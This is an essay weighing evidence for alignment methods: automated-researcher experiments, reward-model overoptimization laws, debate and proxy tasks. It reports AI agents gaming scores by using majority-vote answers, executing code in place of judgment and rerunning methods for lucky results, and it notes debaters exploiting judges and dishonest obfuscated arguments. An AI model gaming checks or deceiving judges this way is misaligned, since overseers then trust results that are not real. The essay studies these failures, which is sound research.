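A benchmark win can be real and still not lead to a useful product. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described an experiment in which AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model using a weak one as its teacher. The weak model stands in for humans, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Ideally, the strong model would learn what the teacher is trying to convey without copying its mistakes. The score measures how close it gets:

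performance gap recovered = (strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the strong model would get 80% right if it learned from correct answers. A score of 0 means the strong model also gets 60% after learning from the weak one, and a score of 1 means it reaches 80%.

Two human researchers spent a week improving four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23 on a set of chat tasks. That score would mean getting 64.6% of questions right in the example above. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, or 800 hours in total, which cost about $18,000. They could run experiments, share their findings, and send each idea to a server that returned its score. They reached 0.97, or 79.4% in the example.

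Anthropic then tested whether the agents' ideas worked in other settings. On new kinds of task, the best method scored 0.94 in maths and 0.47 in coding, still twice the human result. The second-best method scored 0.75 in maths but made the model worse at coding. Anthropic also tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system, and found no statistically significant improvement.

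The production trial was simple and covered only one idea, so the method might work in production with more effort. But anyone who saw only the benchmark score of 0.97 would probably have expected a clear improvement. The agents tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they were given. The attempt to adopt the method was a harder test than the benchmark, and it was informative because Anthropic measured and published the result.

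Some agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In maths, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the teacher. In coding, an agent ran the programs to see whether they worked, instead of having the strong model judge them. People discovered these tricks by inspecting the methods and disqualified the entries, which would have looked like successes from their scores alone.

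### Ten alignment failures

A follow-up in August 2026 made the score harder to exploit. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten problems in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. For each problem, the agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five benchmarks at once, without seeing the test questions. Each method had about half an hour of training on one GPU.

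For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They combined the shares using a geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n shares), so a method had to help on every benchmark to score above zero. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks but does nothing on a third, its arithmetic mean is 33%, while its geometric mean is zero.

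For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved the model's score on a second benchmark that the agents didn't know about. Chen and colleagues then used Petri, an automated auditor that generates new scenarios and can test a model over several turns. The selected methods reduced misbehaviour in almost all of these audits and also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

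This is much better evidence of an effect than a single score, but it has limits. After training, the models followed instructions less accurately in all ten cases, with drops of 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues still counted the models' general abilities as preserved, because their check could not reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Someone who adopted one of these methods in a product might notice the loss quickly.

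The comparison with humans is also uneven. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours but could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result on each problem was the best of about 150 scored attempts. If 150 equally good methods have random errors with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score will be about five points above the average by luck alone. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a higher score.

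Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. The early version's alignment score reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. But here the agents were optimising directly for the Petri audits, so the audits could no longer serve as an independent check. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that all these tests are only proxies for behaviour in real use, and that they don't know whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

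### Over-optimising a learned reward

Theorists had long expected problems of this kind. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, and in RLHF that measure is the reward model's score.

A simple theory predicts disappointment but no disaster. Suppose that an answer's score is its true quality X plus random noise Z. Selecting the answers with the highest scores then favours lucky noise as well as quality. If both are normally distributed and independent, the expected gain in quality is

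gain in score × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where Var is the variance. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, half the apparent gain is real. More selection always helps under this theory, just by less than the score suggests.

More worryingly, the reward model may fail on unusual answers. If longer answers in its training data were usually better, it may learn to reward length, and keep rewarding it when extra length no longer helps. Strong optimisation would then produce bad answers that score well.

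In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimized against an imperfect reward model. Collecting enough human judgments would have been very expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices. They then used the smaller models to optimize a language model's answers and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

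They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. The gain in the gold score, R, followed these curves:

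Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α describes the initial benefit of optimisation, and β describes how quickly over-optimisation cancels it. With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the answers improve until d = 2.5, then get worse, and at d = 5 are no better than the originals. The smaller reward models' own scores keep rising well past the peak.

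The fall rules out the simple noise theory as a full explanation. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula for the curve using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000.

In the same experiment, larger reward models and more comparisons reduced overoptimization. The usual RLHF penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold score achievable at a given distance from that model. Gao and colleagues caution that this last result may depend on their settings.

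Later research extended the theory. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that have no separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for true quality. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived from a simple mathematical model how much improvement a given amount of data can support. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence from the original model, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

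√min(log M, K)

Results from new experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model fit this formula closely. The formula implies that adding comparisons has steeply diminishing returns. Increasing them from a thousand to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by at most about 41%. Moving further from the original model than the data can support brings no extra benefit and risks over-optimisation.

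Ordinary users of RLHF could not have discovered the curve just by using the method. They would have seen the reward model's score rise, but they had no gold score to compare it with, and a product slightly past its peak may still be better than the original. RLHF's popularity was therefore no evidence about where the peak was. The experiment supports an explanation claim because it shows how optimising an imperfect reward can first improve answers and then make them worse.

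Gao and colleagues' study does not show how much RLHF optimization is safe when the feedback comes from real people. The gold model's preferences were correct by definition, whereas people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a true one. The models being trained were also too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

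### AI safety via debate

Theory is most useful for questions that nobody can test yet, such as how people could supervise an AI system far more capable than they are. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two copies of such a system argue with each other. Each copy answers a question, and then they take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

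Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a proof from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, this program can answer only fairly easy questions. With two perfect debaters, it can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them would take exponentially long.

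The proof uses the fact that any PSPACE question can take the form

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

The question is whether Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, for every reply x₁ by Bob, she has a further statement x₂, and so on, until H accepts her case. In a debate, Alice and Bob make these statements in turn, and with perfect play Alice wins exactly when the answer is yes.

For example, suppose Alice says there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. The judge doesn't have time to check them all, so Alice must also say how many there are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these two counts must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and they continue in the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime, so Alice can win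 only if her original total was true.

Adoption could not have established this, because nobody has a system with unlimited computing power to try. But the proof applies to people and real AI systems only if human judges evaluate the final statements reliably, lies are harder to defend than to refute, training produces debaters that play well, and the debaters are about as capable as systems trained without debate. If each of these assumptions independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 41%. Irving and colleagues described the complexity results as analogies and said that only experiments could show whether debate works in practice.

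"AI Safety via Debate" reported a small experiment in which two programs argued about which handwritten digit was in an image. Each could reveal only a few pixels to a judge, which was also a program. When the judge saw six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Researchers later found a serious weakness, now called the obfuscated arguments problem, in one version of debate. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many difficult claims, at least one of them false. The honest debater may know that the argument is flawed and still be unable to find the false claim. The original proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, so it didn't rule this out for real systems. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves results for debates in which the honest side can win with limited computation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator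 Debate* (2025) changes the rules so that one side breaks the question into claims and the other only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true.

Much of the work on debate remained theoretical for years, and experiments had mixed results. According to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without such an advantage, it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

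In the researchers' own experiments, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Judges chose between two statements before and after a debate, and about half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements instead. The five human experiments had 507 participants.

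This is encouraging, but random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The results were less clear when weaker AI models acted as judges. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could have been due to chance. The unclear results are a practical problem because human time is expensive, so companies would probably want to use AI judges for most debates.

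Researchers have recently begun to train models through debate as well. Carro and colleagues describe one 2026 study in which this training improved accuracy on maths problems, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. Another study found the first evidence that debate training leads to less reward hacking than a standard method that uses feedback from an AI model. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

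Debate's low uptake was weak evidence against it, since people could still judge most AI answers without it. The proof that a weak judge could in principle supervise much stronger debaters was somewhat better evidence in its favour. But only experiments could show how easily a real judge would make mistakes.

### Proxy tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends using proxy tasks to get evidence now about progress towards distant goals. The team uses the term for tasks that researchers can measure on today's models, chosen because success should indicate progress towards the real goal. For example, the team tested whether sparse autoencoders help to detect harmful requests.

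Failure on a well-chosen proxy task can be more informative than success. Suppose a method that will help with the real goal has an 80% chance of succeeding on the task, and one that won't help has a 40% chance. A reader who starts 20% confident that the method will help should go up to 33% if it succeeds and down to 8% if it fails.

The usual objection to benchmark wins is that optimising a proxy makes it a worse measure of the goal. If researchers adjust a method hundreds of times, it may have a 95% chance of eventually passing the benchmark even if it won't help with the goal, compared with 99% if it will. Passing then raises a reader's confidence that the method will help from 20% to only 21%. Something similar happened with unlearning, where researchers chose methods that lowered a test score, but these methods often hid the knowledge instead of removing it.

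The objection is stronger when researchers optimise the proxy more. Using a task once to choose between three methods optimises the proxy far less than training a model on it for a week. Chen and colleagues also showed that using several different benchmarks, and keeping another one secret, can help. But Gao and colleagues could see the peak only because they had a gold score. Researchers working on future systems have no such score, so they can't tell from the proxy when further improvement has stopped helping. They can decide in advance how long to use a task before replacing it.

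### Comparing the evidence

Controlled trials avoid some of the problems with adoption, benchmark wins and theoretical arguments. They compare results with and without a technique while keeping other conditions as similar as possible. Trials can use benchmark tasks, and auditing games can be controlled trials if similar auditors work with and without a tool. Randomly assigning people or models to the two groups makes it less likely that some other difference explains the result. The table compares how well each kind of evidence can support the three claims people make about a technique.

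| Evidence | Claims it can support | How it fails | What makes it stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Effect, if users would notice a failure. Rarely explanation or importance | People copy one another, or choose a technique because it is convenient or profitable | Users test it separately, compare it with simpler methods and publish their failures |
| Benchmark win | Effect, on similar models and tasks. Importance only if the tasks resemble the real problem | The score follows general capability, depends on the scoring method, or is the luckiest of many attempts | Researchers compare the same model before and after, and use several benchmarks and a secret test |
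| Theoretical argument | Explanation, and importance for systems that don't exist yet, if the assumptions hold | An assumption is false, or leaves out a practical limit such as computing power or a judge's mistakes | The theory makes predictions that could fail, and researchers test its assumptions separately |
| Controlled trial | Effect, and explanation if the trial changes only the supposed cause. Importance only in realistic conditions | The setting is artificial, the trial is too small, or the comparison leaves out a good simple method | Researchers assign groups at random, include strong baselines, and other teams replicate the result in realistic settings |
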